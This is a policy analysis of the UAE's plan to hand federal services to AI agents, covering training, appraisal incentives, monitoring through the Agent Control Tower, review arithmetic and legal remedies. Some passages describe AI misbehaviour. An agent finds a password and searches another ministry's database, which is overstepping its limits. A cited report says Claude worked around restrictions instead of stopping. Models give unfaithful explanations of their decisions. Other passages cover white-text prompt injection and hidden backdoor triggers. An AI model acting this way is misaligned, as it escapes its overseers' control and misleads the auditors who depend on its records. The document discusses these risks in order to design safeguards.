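Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. Running one in Abu Dhabi does not send data to China, because the downloaded file is a set of numbers that cannot transmit anything. Only the software around it could do that, and the operators can block its connections. Problems in the model's behaviour are harder to rule out. Its developer may have trained it to avoid subjects that are sensitive in Beijing, or somebody may have hidden a flaw that appears only when the model reads a certain phrase. Avoiding sensitive subjects would rarely affect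 an accountancy licence but could distort a foreign policy briefing for the Cabinet. American models can have hidden flaws too, and the ministry has fewer ways to look for them in a closed model.

Choosing a Chinese model could also annoy Washington. Semafor reports that earlier administrations withheld chips because they feared American technology would leak to China through the UAE. The remaining restrictions that Covington describes mainly cover using chips to train models for Chinese companies, so running a downloaded Chinese model should not break them. American officials might still raise the issue when they next review the UAE's status.

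The UAE could use its own Falcon models or American and European open-weight ones, if they are good enough for the task. But an Emirati model can still be based on a Chinese one. K2 Think, which Abu Dhabi's Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence and G42 released in 2025, builds on a model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

For most ministries, complete independence would cost more than it is worth. The licensing ministry could use a closed model for difficult cases, with the applicants' names removed, and an open-weight model in a state data centre for the rest. For one day each month, it could send every case to the open-weight model to see how many more applications its officials would have to decide themselves if the closed model became unavailable.

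## How federal employees are trained and judged

Whichever model a ministry runs, its employees have to set the agent's permissions, write its instructions and notice its mistakes. In May the Cabinet approved a programme to train all 80,000 federal employees for this. The government has also told ministers it will judge them on how quickly they adopt the technology.

### The training programme

According to Gulf Today, the programme divides employees into five categories: leaders, technical staff, specialists, the general workforce, and the trainers who will teach everyone else. Their training needs differ a lot. In the invented ministry that licenses accountants, the undersecretary has to decide whether an agent may refuse anyone a licence, while a clerk has to recognise a draft refusal based on a misreading of an employer's letter.

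Universities and technology companies provide the teaching. Abu Dhabi's Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), for example, signed an agreement in May with the Federal Authority for Government Human Resources (FAHR), the federal personnel office. Employees are to practise building and managing agents for real government work, and senior leaders get separate courses, according to FAHR's *UAE Government announces strategic knowledge partnership with MBZUAI* (2026).

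FAHR started with the trainers. It plans to train 1,000 Emirati employees from 50 federal entities in four groups of 250. Each group will get 60 hours of training over three months. FAHR's *Launch of the First Cohort of the Train-the-Trainer Programme for Agentic AI* (2026) gives the start date as 3 September. If the groups run back to back, the last will finish around September 2027, seven months before the April 2028 deadline.

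Each trainer would have about 80 colleagues to teach. If every employee got the same 60 hours, the training would take 4.8 million working hours, or a year's work for almost 2,700 people. Most employees will probably get a much shorter course, and calling them "experts", as the government does, would then be an exaggeration.

The training also came late for the first services. When the 90-day sprints ended in September, the first trainers had barely started their course.

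A digital learning platform, still in development in November, could reach people faster than the trainers can. Al Bayan reported that the platform will assess employees' skills and suggest a training plan for each person's job. The assessment will be most useful if it tests judgement, which a certificate for finishing a course would not show. For example, it could give a clerk 20 draft licence decisions, three of them wrong, and check how many of the errors she finds.

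It is also unclear who the 80,000 are. FAHR's *UAE Government Launches HR AI Agent* (September 2025) said its new personnel assistant would serve more than 50,000 employees. The other 30,000 or so may work for federal bodies that run their own personnel systems. If so, FAHR will find it harder to check what they have learned.

### The nine training companies

The nine companies that joined the training programme on 27 November are Etisalat, Inception42, Presight, AI71, Microsoft, Google Cloud, Oracle, Amazon Web Services and Accenture, as Ata reported. Seven of them are also FedAI partners. The other two are Accenture, an international consulting firm, and AI71, an Abu Dhabi company that sells applications based on the Falcon models. The government has 19 partners across both lists.

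Most of the companies that teach federal employees also want to sell agents to their ministries. A Microsoft course will probably use Microsoft's tools, and an official who has practised on them for weeks may well recommend them when the ministry buys an agent, which would add to the risk of lock-in. Still, people learn more from a tool they will use at work than from a general lecture. The list also includes four competing cloud companies, so no single supplier controls what employees learn.

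A bigger problem is that the companies have little reason to teach employees when a ministry should abolish a form or write a simple program instead of building an agent, because no supplier of agents profits from that advice. MBZUAI is in a better position to give it, though it also develops models with G42.

### How the government judges ministers

When Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid announced the 50 per cent target in April, he said the government would assess ministers, directors general and entities over the next two years on their part in meeting it. According to Dubai Media Office, his criteria are the ability to adopt the transformation, speed in implementing the new standards, understanding of the new technology, and mastery of AI tools.

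A minister could do well on all of these measures while the ministry's decisions got worse. The April framework assesses performance and impact as a basis for using agents more widely. The announcement does not say that a minister whose agents make many mistakes will get a lower rating.

### How the appraisal system works

Ordinary employees come under an appraisal system called Injazati, Arabic for "my achievements", which took effect in January 2026, before the Agentic AI Project began. Each employee agrees three to five objectives with a manager, who compares the results with the targets at the end of the year. The objectives make up 80 per cent of the rating for senior officials and 60 per cent for the lower grades it covers. Behaviour makes up the rest. The table shows the main consequences, from FAHR's *Injazati System* (2025).

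| Rating | Result against target | Usual share of staff | Maximum annual bonus | Can the employee move up a grade? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, exceptional | Over 125% | Up to 5% | 2 months' pay | Yes, exceptionally by two |
| 4, exceeds expectations | 101–125% | Up to 15% | 1.5 months' pay | Yes, by one |
| 3, meets expectations | 81–100% | 60–80% | 1 month's pay | No |
| 2, below expectations | 65–80% | Up to 15% | None | No |
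| 1, unacceptable | Under 65% | Up to 5% | None | No, and may lose the job after two warnings |

Bonuses and promotions also depend on the entity's budget. In a normal year, at most a fifth of employees can get a rating that allows them to move up a grade, so colleagues compete for those ratings.

The system rewards people for agreeing to low targets. Suppose an official is rated only on the number of agents she launches. If her target is four and she launches five, she reaches exactly 125 per cent of it and gets a 4. If she talks her manager down to a target of three and launches only four, she reaches 133 per cent and gets a 5. A committee in each entity reviews the ratings and might notice this, but only if it knew how hard each target was.

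The training is linked to promotion only indirectly, through employees' objectives. These have to follow from their entity's plans, so once a ministry plans to convert half its services to AI agents, its officials are likely to get targets for that work. People who have done the training should find those targets easier to meet. The appraisal rules do not mention agentic AI, and in its announcements about the training, FAHR doesn't promise a promotion for completing it.

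FAHR can also give employees credit for contributing to national initiatives and decide how much that credit counts. Ohood Al Roumi chairs FAHR and leads the project's training track, so she could easily add the Agentic AI Project to those initiatives. Jahiz, an older training platform, is a precedent. Federal employees earn badges on it for new skills, and the UAE Government's *Strategies for improving digital skills and eGovernment literacy* describes a personal file of these skills that is linked to the employee's appraisal.

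Managers could judge the same behaviour in opposite ways under the behavioural part of the appraisal. FAHR's list of undesirable traits includes "prioritizing speed over quality", a sensible safeguard in a programme with a two-year deadline, but also resistance to change. If the clerk objects to a new agent because it misreads employers' letters, one manager may praise her attention to quality and another may mark her down for resisting change. A manager whose own rating depends on launching the agent is more likely to mark her down.

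### Prizes for the best agents

Middle East AI News sees the prizes at the Ministry of Cabinet Affairs and the Presidential Court as part of an effort to encourage competition. Such prizes are harder to game than a count of agents because judges can assess what each entry achieved.

However, a prize for agents favours work that produces an agent. An official who abolishes an unnecessary certificate may save applicants more time than any of the winners, but would have nothing to enter. The two bodies could fix this by opening the prizes to any improvement with a measured result.

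### What pressure does to a ministry

Pressure from the top can end delays that officials otherwise have no reason to end. Suppose the licensing ministry verifies foreign degrees by writing to each university, which takes three weeks, although the education ministry already has a register of verified degrees. Officials have discussed sharing the register for two years, but each ministry's lawyers see a risk in agreeing, and nobody gets into trouble for waiting. If the licensing minister's own rating depends on the result, the minister has a reason to phone the education minister and settle the matter that week. It is also clear whom to blame if nothing happens.

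The same minister could also look good with much less effort. To illustrate with invented figures, the ministry's director of services could add an AI model that writes confirmation emails to the old program that handles 820,000 renewals a year, and call the result a renewal agent. The director could instead rebuild the accountancy licensing process, which handles 20,000 applications a year, so that an agent prepares each case and an official spends 12 minutes on it, down from 30.

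| | Renamed renewal program | Rebuilt accountancy licence |
|---|---|---|
| Time to launch | 2 weeks | 9 months |
| Transactions "converted" in a year | 820,000 | 20,000 |
| Staff hours saved in a year | 0 | 6,000 |

A director under pressure to show quick adoption would choose the renamed program. Calling this dishonest would be hard, because the official wording is loose enough to include it. If the rating instead depended on hours saved and on how many wrong decisions an outside auditor found in a sample, the director would choose the licence.

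Research on English hospitals in the 2000s supports both sides of this argument. The government set strict targets for waiting times, published the results and threatened to dismiss managers who missed them. Carol Propper and colleagues compared England with Scotland, where hospitals were not under the same pressure, and found that waiting times fell more in England. They found little sign that hospitals neglected other care to shorten waits.

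But *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood, 2006) described a good deal of cheating under the same system. Ambulance services were supposed to reach 75 per cent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. There was strong evidence that staff in about a third of the services had altered recorded times to bring them under the limit.

The English targets were easier to check than the UAE's target. Eight minutes means the same thing everywhere, so an inspector with the original call records could find the altered times. To challenge the renewal agent, an inspector would first need a definition of a converted service, but each ministry chooses its own indicators.

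The pressure is therefore likely to work best on problems like the degree register, where everyone can see whether the two ministries share the data. It will probably do harm where ministries can choose what to count. It could also give officials who check an agent's work a reason to approve drafts without reading them closely, if they have speed targets.

The government could fairly easily keep the pressure and reduce the harm by publishing one definition of a converted service, excluding programs that ran without staff before April 2026, and having someone outside the ministry count the conversions.

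### What officials say about jobs

The clearest statement that AI will free employees rather than replace them concerns Abu Dhabi's emirate government. *We need AI to make government more human, not less* (Al Naqbi, 2026) argues that AI would free up employees' time for more complex human tasks. Federal leaders have mostly offered general reassurances. Sheikh Mohammed said in April that "people come first" and that the government aimed to involve its employees fully in the change. In September, Al Gergawi said the transformation begins with people as well as technology, Al Bayan reported.

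None of this is a promise to keep the same number of jobs. The April announcement also lists lower operating costs among the project's aims, and salaries are usually a large part of the cost of running a public service. The April announcement, the May Cabinet decision and the November announcement of the training companies give no figure for jobs that the government will cut, move or protect.

They do not cite an independent survey of federal employees either. Al Bayan reported, citing Stanford University's AI Index, that more than 80 per cent of employees in the UAE regularly use AI tools at work. That figure covers employees across the country and does not show whether federal staff trust the agents or fear for their jobs. An anonymous survey of federal staff could cover both questions, and whether managers have pressed them to describe old programs as agents.

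FAHR's own personnel assistant, which answers questions about employment rules and handles employee requests, shows how large the effect on jobs could be. FAHR expects it to save about 170,000 working hours a year, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE authority deploys HR AI app for 50,000 employees*. That equals the work of about 94 full-time employees at 1,800 hours a year each. Those employees could move to other work, or the government could leave their posts empty when they retire or resign.

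Under the second option, the workforce would shrink and people who would otherwise have been hired would lose out, but officials could truthfully say that no employee had lost a job because of AI. If 5 per cent of employees left each year and nobody replaced them, a department of 100 would have about 90 people after two years and 60 after ten.

Emirati and foreign employees may also fare differently. In Al Bayan's *الإمارات تطلق شراكات استراتيجية لتدريب 80 ألف موظف في «الذكاء الاصطناعي»* (2026), Sheikh Mansour says the training partnerships aim to give national staff the skills of the future. The government has strong political reasons to keep Emiratis employed. Foreign employees whose right to live in the country depends on their job have more to lose if a ministry does not renew their contract.

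A new law requires human review of decisions, recommendations and procedures that AI produces in the federal government, according to The National's *UAE issues new rules for AI use in federal government* (2026), published on 8 December. This could protect some jobs, but reviewing a case can take much less time than preparing it, so ministries may still need fewer people than before.

Dubai can already track such changes in its own government. *Dubai rolls out single workforce productivity system across 32 government entities* (Ata, 2026) describes a system that links staffing and spending to service results. If similar figures were published every year for each federal ministry, employees could see whether the hours that agents save go into better services or into a smaller workforce.

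## How people can oversee the agents

The government has disclosed more about how it will check agents' decisions afterwards than about when an official must approve them first. A monitoring system called the Agent Control Tower is meant for the later checks.

### The Agent Control Tower

Omar Al Olama, the AI minister, described the tower at a panel discussion in Dubai in October 2026. According to Emarat Al Youm, he said it tracks the AI agents used in federal services and records their actions and how they make decisions. AI systems and employees can audit those records continuously, which should reduce the risk of agents departing from what they were assigned to do. Sky News Arabia reported that this was the first time the UAE had revealed the system.

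| | What Al Olama disclosed | What the government has not published |
|---|---|---|
| What the tower watches | Agents used in federal services | How many agents it covers, and whether they include agents for internal work such as payroll |
| What it records | Actions and decision-making | Which details, and how long it keeps them |
| Who audits the records | AI systems and employees | Which office the employees work for, how many there are and what share of cases they read |
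| What it can stop | No stopping power in his reported remarks | Whether it can block an action or switch off an agent, and who can order that |

In Faisal's account, the AI systems and human reviewers instead audit the tower itself. Al Olama's version is more likely to be right, since auditors need the agents' records to find the agents' mistakes. But somebody should audit the tower too, because auditors can't find a mistake that the tower failed to record.

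Whether the tower can stop an agent depends on how engineers connect it. If every request an agent makes, such as one to enter a refusal in a register, has to pass through the tower, the tower can block requests that break a rule. If the tower only receives copies, it can alert an official, but the refusal may already have taken effect. The name is weak evidence that the tower has some power to intervene, since air traffic controllers can order a pilot to turn around.

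A record of "decision-making" also has limits. The tower can record exactly which documents an agent opened and which requests it sent, but the model's written explanation of its decision is less reliable. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding hints to exam questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint to reach its answer, it mentioned the hint only 25 per cent of the time. Newer models may do better, but an auditor should still compare the explanation with the documents.

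The agents may also change between audits. In April Sheikh Mohammed said that AI would "even evaluate results and introduce improvements in real time", according to Dubai Media Office. If an agent starts to follow new instructions on Tuesday, an audit of Monday's cases is no longer good evidence of how well it works now. The tower would have to record which version handled each case, and auditors would have to start a new sample after every important change.

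### Prior approval and later review

Suppose three agents each make a mistake. The first accepts a forged employment contract and renews an engineer's residence visa. The second bills a company AED 100,000 in tax that it didn't owe, because it had exported the goods. The third mistakes a gift from a woman's brother for a regular salary and refuses her monthly income support.

| Mistake | With prior approval | With later review |
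|---|---|---|
| Visa renewed on a forged contract | An official can stop the renewal, but may miss a good forgery when looking at one contract at a time | An auditor may notice the same signature on 40 contracts, but only after 40 people have received visas |
| Wrong tax bill | An auditor can stop the bill by looking up the export records | The company gets the bill, probably complains and has it corrected |
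| Benefit wrongly refused | An official can stop the refusal by reading the bank statement | The woman goes without the money until somebody checks her case, which may never happen |

Prior approval works only if the official looks at the evidence. If the screen shows only "monthly salary: AED 9,000" and a button to approve the refusal, the official has no reason to suspect that the money was a gift.

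Later review is better at finding patterns, and it works well when the government can easily reverse a mistake, for example by cancelling a visa or refunding a tax payment. The government can also pay the woman the support she missed, but by then she may have lost her flat over unpaid rent.

Neither method works well if it covers only the cases that officials or the public notice. Suppose the tax agent overlooks AED 100,000 that another company owes. There is no bill for an auditor to approve, and the company will not complain about paying too little. To find such mistakes, the tax authority has to check a random sample of the returns the agent closed without a bill. Dubai Protocol's *Mohammed bin Rashid attends national retreat showcasing projects* (2026) describes the federal tax audit agent as a way to improve compliance and shorten audits. If the authority measured only audit speed, an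 agent that closed too many cases would appear to be working well.

It therefore makes sense to have a person sign off on refusals and other decisions that can do lasting harm before they take effect, and to let agents complete routine approvals that people review later. Some approvals, such as a surgeon's licence, also need sign-off first because the dangerous mistake is granting one to an unqualified applicant.

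### What the rules require

Maryam Al Hammadi, the Cabinet's secretary general, said in January that "responsibility and authority must always remain firmly human", according to the UAE Cabinet's *Maryam Al Hammadi* (2026). Three months later the government announced its target of autonomous decision-making. The two are compatible if a minister stays responsible for decisions that agents make alone, but then human authority does not mean that an official reads each file.

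*Human-centric AI* (2026), from the Indian magazine The Week, reports that UAE officials will still exercise judgement over "consequential matters", but cites no rule that defines these. It warns that in India, an agent that automatically cancelled a benefit or denied a pension could magnify the harm from existing identification errors. It suggests letting agents gather evidence and recommend a decision, while people review the decisions that matter most.

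The new federal law goes further by requiring human review of AI decisions. It matters a great deal to the woman who applied for income support whether that review must happen before she receives the refusal.

The details may come from the project's strategy track. Middle East AI News' *UAE launches strategic track for federal Agentic AI project* mentions "task classification frameworks", which could sort tasks by how much an agent may do alone. Ranjan, an IDC analyst, similarly told Computer Weekly that governments should decide in advance which decisions AI can make alone, which need human review and which people must lead. He also wants them to keep auditing models after launch, partly because bias is a particular concern in a population with as many languages and cultures as the UAE's.

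At the October panel, Al Olama called for rules that prevent autonomous systems from deciding to kill people or launch missiles. The government could publish a list of similar limits for public services, starting with the refusals that an agent may never issue alone.

### How many people it would take

Suppose that agents handled 154 million transactions, half of the 308 million digital transactions that Dubai Media Office reported for 2025, and that a full-time reviewer works 1,800 hours a year.

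| What people check | Cases a year | Minutes per case | Full-time reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent of cases | 1.54 million | 5 | About 71 |
| Every case | 154 million | 5 | About 7,100 |
| Every refusal, if agents refuse 1 case in 100 | 1.54 million | 15 | About 214 |
| 1,000 cases from each of 817 services | 817,000 | 5 | About 38 |

Checking everything would take about 9 per cent of the 80,000 federal employees, which is possible but would use up much of the time that agents are supposed to save. Having people approve every refusal beforehand looks feasible, even if each case took three times as long.

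If the agents were 99 per cent accurate, they would get 1.54 million cases wrong. A random 1 per cent check would include only about 15,400 of those, leaving more than 1.5 million mistakes unexamined. Reviewers can use such a sample to measure how often the agents fail, but it cannot protect most applicants.

These figures are rough. Many digital transactions are simple payments or downloads, which agents might handle with far better than 99 per cent accuracy. But five minutes is far too short to check a tax assessment. If the average check took half an hour, the 1 per cent sample would need about 428 people.

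Supervision could be much less close than this in practice. Open Innovation AI, a FedAI partner, expects that one government employee may work with dozens of agents. An official who had to approve every case from 30 agents, each finishing 20 cases an hour, would have six seconds per case.

AI auditors can help because they can read every case. Suppose an AI auditor catches 90 per cent of the mistakes and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the correct cases. It would flag about 2.9 million cases a year, and slightly more than half would be false alarms. About 135 people could review all the flagged cases, spending five minutes on each. The agents' undetected mistakes would fall from 1.54 million to 154,000.

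However, this assumes that the auditor and the agents make different mistakes. If both use the same model, the auditor may also mistake the brother's gift for a salary. Suppose the auditor makes half of the same mistakes as the agents and catches 90 per cent of the rest. It would then miss 55 per cent of all the agents' mistakes, or about 847,000 cases. The government could reduce this risk by using a different company's model for the audit and testing that model on cases that people have already checked.

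### Do reviewers catch the mistakes?

The arithmetic so far holds only if people notice a mistake when they look at it. Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's suggestion too much, can affect even experts.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with the help of suggestions that the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The researchers deliberately made 12 of the 40 suggestions in the main part of the test wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80 per cent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20 per cent when it was wrong. The accuracy of the most experienced fell from 82 to 46 per cent.

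A government reviewer might do even worse, because the mistakes would be rarer. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images similar to luggage scans. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only 1 per cent did. Reading a benefit file is a different task, but a reviewer who has just approved 99 correct drafts will probably read the next one less carefully too. If the 7,100 reviewers missed 30 per cent of the agents' mistakes, 462,000 wrong decisions a year would get through even though they checked every case.

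Other studies are more encouraging. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff used a computer's risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. A technical fault had produced some wrong scores, and staff were less likely to follow those than the correct ones. They had other information about each family, which may have helped them notice when a score made no sense.

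For *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with 1,345 civil servants. They found no sign that people followed an algorithm's advice more than the same advice from a human expert. This does not contradict the mammography results, since people can trust both kinds of advice too much. The civil servants may also have been more wary than usual, because they took part soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal had publicized the dangers of government algorithms.

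Human review can therefore catch machine errors, but a ministry has to find out how well its own reviewers do it. It could add files with known mistakes to their work and count how many of the mistakes they catch, as airports do when they insert false images of weapons into luggage scans. For a small share of cases, the reviewer could also decide before seeing the agent's draft, which takes longer but prevents them from copying the agent's answer.

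### Sampling and stopping rules

Checking a fixed 1 per cent of each service's cases would be a poor way to choose the sample. In the invented ministry with ten services, reviewers would check 8,200 of the 820,000 simple renewals but only 200 of the 20,000 accountancy licence applications. If the licensing agent got 1 per cent of cases wrong, there would be about a 13 per cent chance that those 200 contained no mistakes.

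The reliability of a random sample depends mainly on its size, and much less on its share of the total. The ministry would do better to check 1,000 cases from each service. If it found ten mistakes, it could be fairly confident that the true error rate was between about 0.5 and 1.8 per cent. It could then take extra samples of the cases that worry it most, such as refusals or letters in languages that the model handles badly.

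Measuring an agent's mistakes is useful only if somebody acts on the results, so the ministry could decide before launch that an agent must stop issuing decisions if a weekly check of 500 cases finds 13 or more mistakes. An agent with a 1 per cent error rate would trigger this rule by chance in only about one week in 500. If an update raised the error rate to 4 per cent, the rule would stop the agent in the first week about 96 per cent of the time.

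Some mistakes should stop an agent at once, without waiting for a weekly count. One deportation order for the wrong person would be enough.

The ministry also needs a way to keep working after it stops the agent. If the officials who used to process applications have moved to other jobs, stopping the agent also stops the service, and managers will be tempted to leave the agent running. A minister whose performance rating depends on rapid adoption has another reason not to stop it. The May governance framework, as Dubai Media Office published it, has no rule for stopping an agent. It would be safer if an auditor outside the ministry could also order a stop.

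### Hidden instructions

Agents are vulnerable to prompt injection, a security problem that ordinary programs mostly avoid, because a model processes its instructions and an applicant's documents as the same kind of text. Someone could add a line of white text to an employer's letter, telling the agent to treat the experience requirement as met. An official would see a normal letter, but the agent might follow the hidden line.

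In July 2025 the Japanese newspaper Nikkei found that 17 research papers contained hidden instructions, some in white text, asking AI tools for a favourable review. Later that year, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that developers may never be able to prevent such attacks completely, and advised them to limit the damage a successful attack can do.

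The licensing ministry could do this by splitting the work. One model, with no access to the register, would read the letter and return only two dates. A conventional program would check that they were dates and calculate the length of experience. The hidden line could still make the model return a false date, but it could not make the agent open other people's files or change the register. The ministry could also check the dates with the employer or against another government record.

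Prior approval does not solve this problem by itself, because the official cannot see the white text. Software that compares the visible page with the text the model receives would help more.

### Actions beyond the assigned task

An agent can also exceed its authority when no one is attacking it. Suppose the licensing agent has to confirm that an accountant isn't suspended, but the register is offline. It should stop and tell an official, but it might instead find an employee's password in an old file and use it to search another ministry's database. Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, in most cases by working around a restriction instead of stopping.

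An official who approves the final licence would probably never learn about the search, because the licence itself could be correct. The Agent Control Tower could be most useful here. If it records every request, an auditor can see that an agent meant to use one register also opened a second. Giving the agent a login that works only for the first register would be better still, because the second would then reject its request.

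### Teams of agents

Many services will need several agents. Mira might collect documents and pass them to a ministry agent that checks the accountant's degree, and a third agent might write the decision. More agents may not mean more checks, because each may leave the checking to the others, much as each person in a crowd may assume that somebody else has called an ambulance.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan et al., November 2026) examined why teams of AI agents can act less safely than a single agent. On software and consulting tasks, agents in teams checked less than single agents and more often ignored problems or passed them on. The paper attributed much of the difference in safety to this diffusion of responsibility. Letting the agents discuss the work in a group chat or criticise each other's work did not reliably help. Naming one agent as safety lead did help, as did having a coordinating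 agent publish a safety specification for the whole team.

These were not government services, so ministries would have to test whether the same measures work on licences and benefits. The measures are easy to try. The ministry could make one agent responsible for confirming that the documents, the register and the draft decision agree before anything reaches the accountant, then put a forged certificate into a test case and see whether the team stops.

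An expert, Pagar, argues in Computer Weekly's *UAEs push towards agentic AI raises stakes for governance and accountability* that each AI system should have a designated owner who is responsible for its performance and risks throughout its life. When a licence passes from Mira to two ministry agents, somebody would have to be responsible for the whole chain. Otherwise each agent's owner could assume that another owner had checked the certificate, just as the agents treated it as already checked.

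## Who answers for an agent's mistake

If every agent has a designated owner, a minister knows whom to call when an agent makes a mistake. But the person harmed needs someone to reverse the decision, explain it and perhaps pay for the damage, and UAE law deals with each of these separately.

### A fine for a lawful export

Suppose a trading company in Sharjah sells machine parts worth AED 2 million to a buyer in Kenya. It charges no value added tax, because exports are exempt from the 5 per cent tax on sales inside the UAE. An AI agent at the Federal Tax Authority compares the company's tax return with its customs papers. After an update by the agent's supplier, the agent misreads the date 03/04 as 4 March instead of 3 April. The shipment now seems to have left before the sale, so the agent treats the parts as never exported. It drafts a tax bill for AED 100,000 and a fine of AED 50,000.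 An official with 60 drafts to clear that morning approves both.

The government's real tax audit agent has the more modest job of helping to check data, according to The National's *UAE launches first batch of AI agents to aid tax audits* (2026). The tax authority is likely to get more agents. Its chairman, the finance minister Sheikh Maktoum bin Mohammed, told the authority to start preparing for the 50 per cent target a week after the government announced it, according to maktoum.ae's *Maktoum bin Mohammed chairs FTA Board of Directors meeting* (2026).

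| | Can it reverse the fine? | Can it explain the fine? | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The official | Only if the authority lets her | She can say what she checked | Probably not, unless she broke the rules |
| The tax authority | Yes | Yes, if it kept the agent's records | It refunds the money, but may not cover other losses |
| The supplier | No | It knows what the update changed | Only under its contract or if a court finds it negligent |

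### Reversing the fine

The UAE Ministry of Finance's *Federal Decree-Law No. 28 of 2022*, on tax procedures, gives the company three main chances to challenge the decision. Before the first, the company can also ask for a review of the tax bill.

| Stage | Who decides | Time to apply | Time to decide | Payment required first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconsideration | The tax authority | 40 working days | 40 working days | None |
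| Objection | A committee of one judge and two tax experts | 40 working days | 20 working days | All the tax: AED 100,000 |
| Appeal | A federal court | 40 working days | No limit in this law | All the tax and half the fine: AED 125,000 |

If the company applies at once and nobody extends a deadline, it should have the committee's answer within about 14 weeks. A large exporter can wait that long, but a small one may not have AED 100,000 to pay a tax it does not owe, and without paying it cannot take its case to the committee. Requiring payment first stops companies from objecting just to delay it, which is reasonable as long as most bills are correct. If agents issue more bills and get more of them wrong, more companies will have to pay tax they do not owe before the committee hears their case.

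The committee's decision is final if the tax and fine total AED 100,000 or less, so the company could not have gone to court if its export had been half as large. Amendments to the law took effect in January 2026, but the main changes listed in Hadef & Partners' *Tax Procedures Law recent amendments* concern refunds, time limits, error correction and binding directives, not these appeals.

An August 2024 ruling by the Union Supreme Court may offer a way around that limit. The court held that everyone has a constitutional right to challenge a final administrative decision, and that nobody may shield such decisions from the courts, according to Mondaq's *Judicial review of health authority decisions*. But that case was about a finding of medical error, and a court might decide that small tax cases already get enough judicial review because a judge chairs the tax committee.

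Outside tax, the general rule in the civil procedure law, UAE Ministry of Justice's *Federal Decree Law No. 42* (2022), gives a person 60 days to ask a court to cancel an administrative decision. Filing a grievance with the government body stops that period, and the body then has 60 days to answer. If it does not answer, the law treats its silence as a rejection, and the person has a new 60-day period to go to court.

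The person would also need a legal ground, and the better one would be that the facts behind the decision were wrong. Hadef & Partners' *Challenging administrative decisions of government in the courts* explains another ground, that officials used their powers for a purpose that does not serve the public interest. That ground fits an agent's mistake badly, because an error such as misreading a date involves no improper purpose.

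### Getting an explanation, or a person

The tax law gives the company a fairly good right to an explanation. The company can see the documents and data behind the bill and the fine, and the authority must give reasons when it decides on a reconsideration request. The company can find the mistake by comparing the customs paper with the date the agent took from it. If the authority hands over only the paper, the company will see a correct document and not know what went wrong.

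For other administrative decisions, the civil procedure law requires a government body to give reasons when it rejects a grievance, but people who never get a reply get no reasons. Agents could improve this by answering every grievance within minutes, but if the model that made the decision also handles the grievance, it may misread the date again.

A right to a human decision is harder to find. The tax law defines a tax auditor as an employee, so an AI agent cannot formally hold that position. But "the Authority" issues the bill, and the articles on bills and fines do not require an employee to have read the file.

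The federal data protection law, UAE Legislation's *Federal Decree by Law Concerning the Protection of Personal Data* (2021), looks much more promising. It lets people ask which decisions about them rest on automated processing, object to those decisions (with some exceptions), and have a human review them on request. Its definition of automated processing includes systems with limited human supervision, so an organisation could not easily avoid the law by having an employee click "approve".

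The law does not apply to "Government Data" or to government entities that control or process personal data. It also protects only people, so the exporter could not use it even against a private company. If an agent rejected a woman's applications for a job and for income support, she could demand that a human review the employer's decision, but this law would give her no such right against the ministry.

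The exclusion also makes it unclear how the law applies to FedAI's suppliers. The law covers state-owned companies, so it should protect the customers of a state-owned data centre. But it does not define "Government Data", and a ministry's files probably remain government data when a supplier processes them. The UAE Government's *Data protection laws* describes the law as protecting "the privacy of individuals in the UAE", which could mislead residents about their rights against ministries.

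Even the job applicant's rights are uncertain in practice. The Cabinet was supposed to issue detailed regulations by March 2022. It had not done so as of June 2026, according to Morgan Lewis' *UAE Establishes Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data* (2026). Companies will have six months to comply once the regulations appear.

A new federal law, reported by The National on 8 December, requires human review of AI decisions. It is the closest thing to a right to a human decision from a ministry. How much it would help the exporter depends on what counts as review and on whether a court would cancel a fine that nobody had reviewed. If approving 60 drafts in a morning counts as review, the law would have made no difference in this case.

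### Paying for the damage

The authority would have to return the AED 150,000 if the company had paid it all. But if the payment had used up the company's cash and made it lose an order worth AED 300,000, the company might not recover that loss. *No Automatic Right to Compensation in the UAE for Illegal Administrative Decisions* (El Tahir, 2015) describes the case of a government employee who lost his job without the proper procedure. The court held that a government body owes compensation only if the flaw concerns the substance of its decision. El Tahir's law firm represented the government side.

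On that reasoning, a company that owed the tax would not have a claim just because an official failed to open the file. The exporter has a stronger claim because it owed nothing, though it would still have to prove that the bill caused the loss.

The UAE has no separate liability rules for AI. Chambers and Partners' *Corporate Governance 2026* (2026) says the general law on negligence may cover harm from how people design, deploy or oversee an AI system. Chambers and Partners' *Doing Business In... 2026* (2026) notes that a revised version of that law took effect on 1 June 2026. Courts have therefore had little time to apply it to AI agents or anything else.

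The Week reports that officials remain responsible for consequential judgements, and the official approved the fine. But if her screen showed only the agent's conclusion and her manager expected 60 approvals before lunch, she had little chance of noticing the error. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, describes how people blame the nearest human operator for the failure of an automated system that the operator barely controlled. Disciplining the official also wouldn't stop the agent from misreading dates.

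The supplier caused the error, but the company has no contract with it and cannot see its records. It would probably be fairest for the authority to pay the company and then recover the money from the supplier. How much it can recover depends on their contract. Suppose the supplier's liability is capped at AED 2 million, and one update costs 3,000 companies AED 10,000 each. The losses total AED 30 million, and the authority would have to cover AED 28 million of that. A ministry that accepts a low cap in return for a low price is taking on that risk, perhaps without noticing.

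### Robodebt and repeated mistakes

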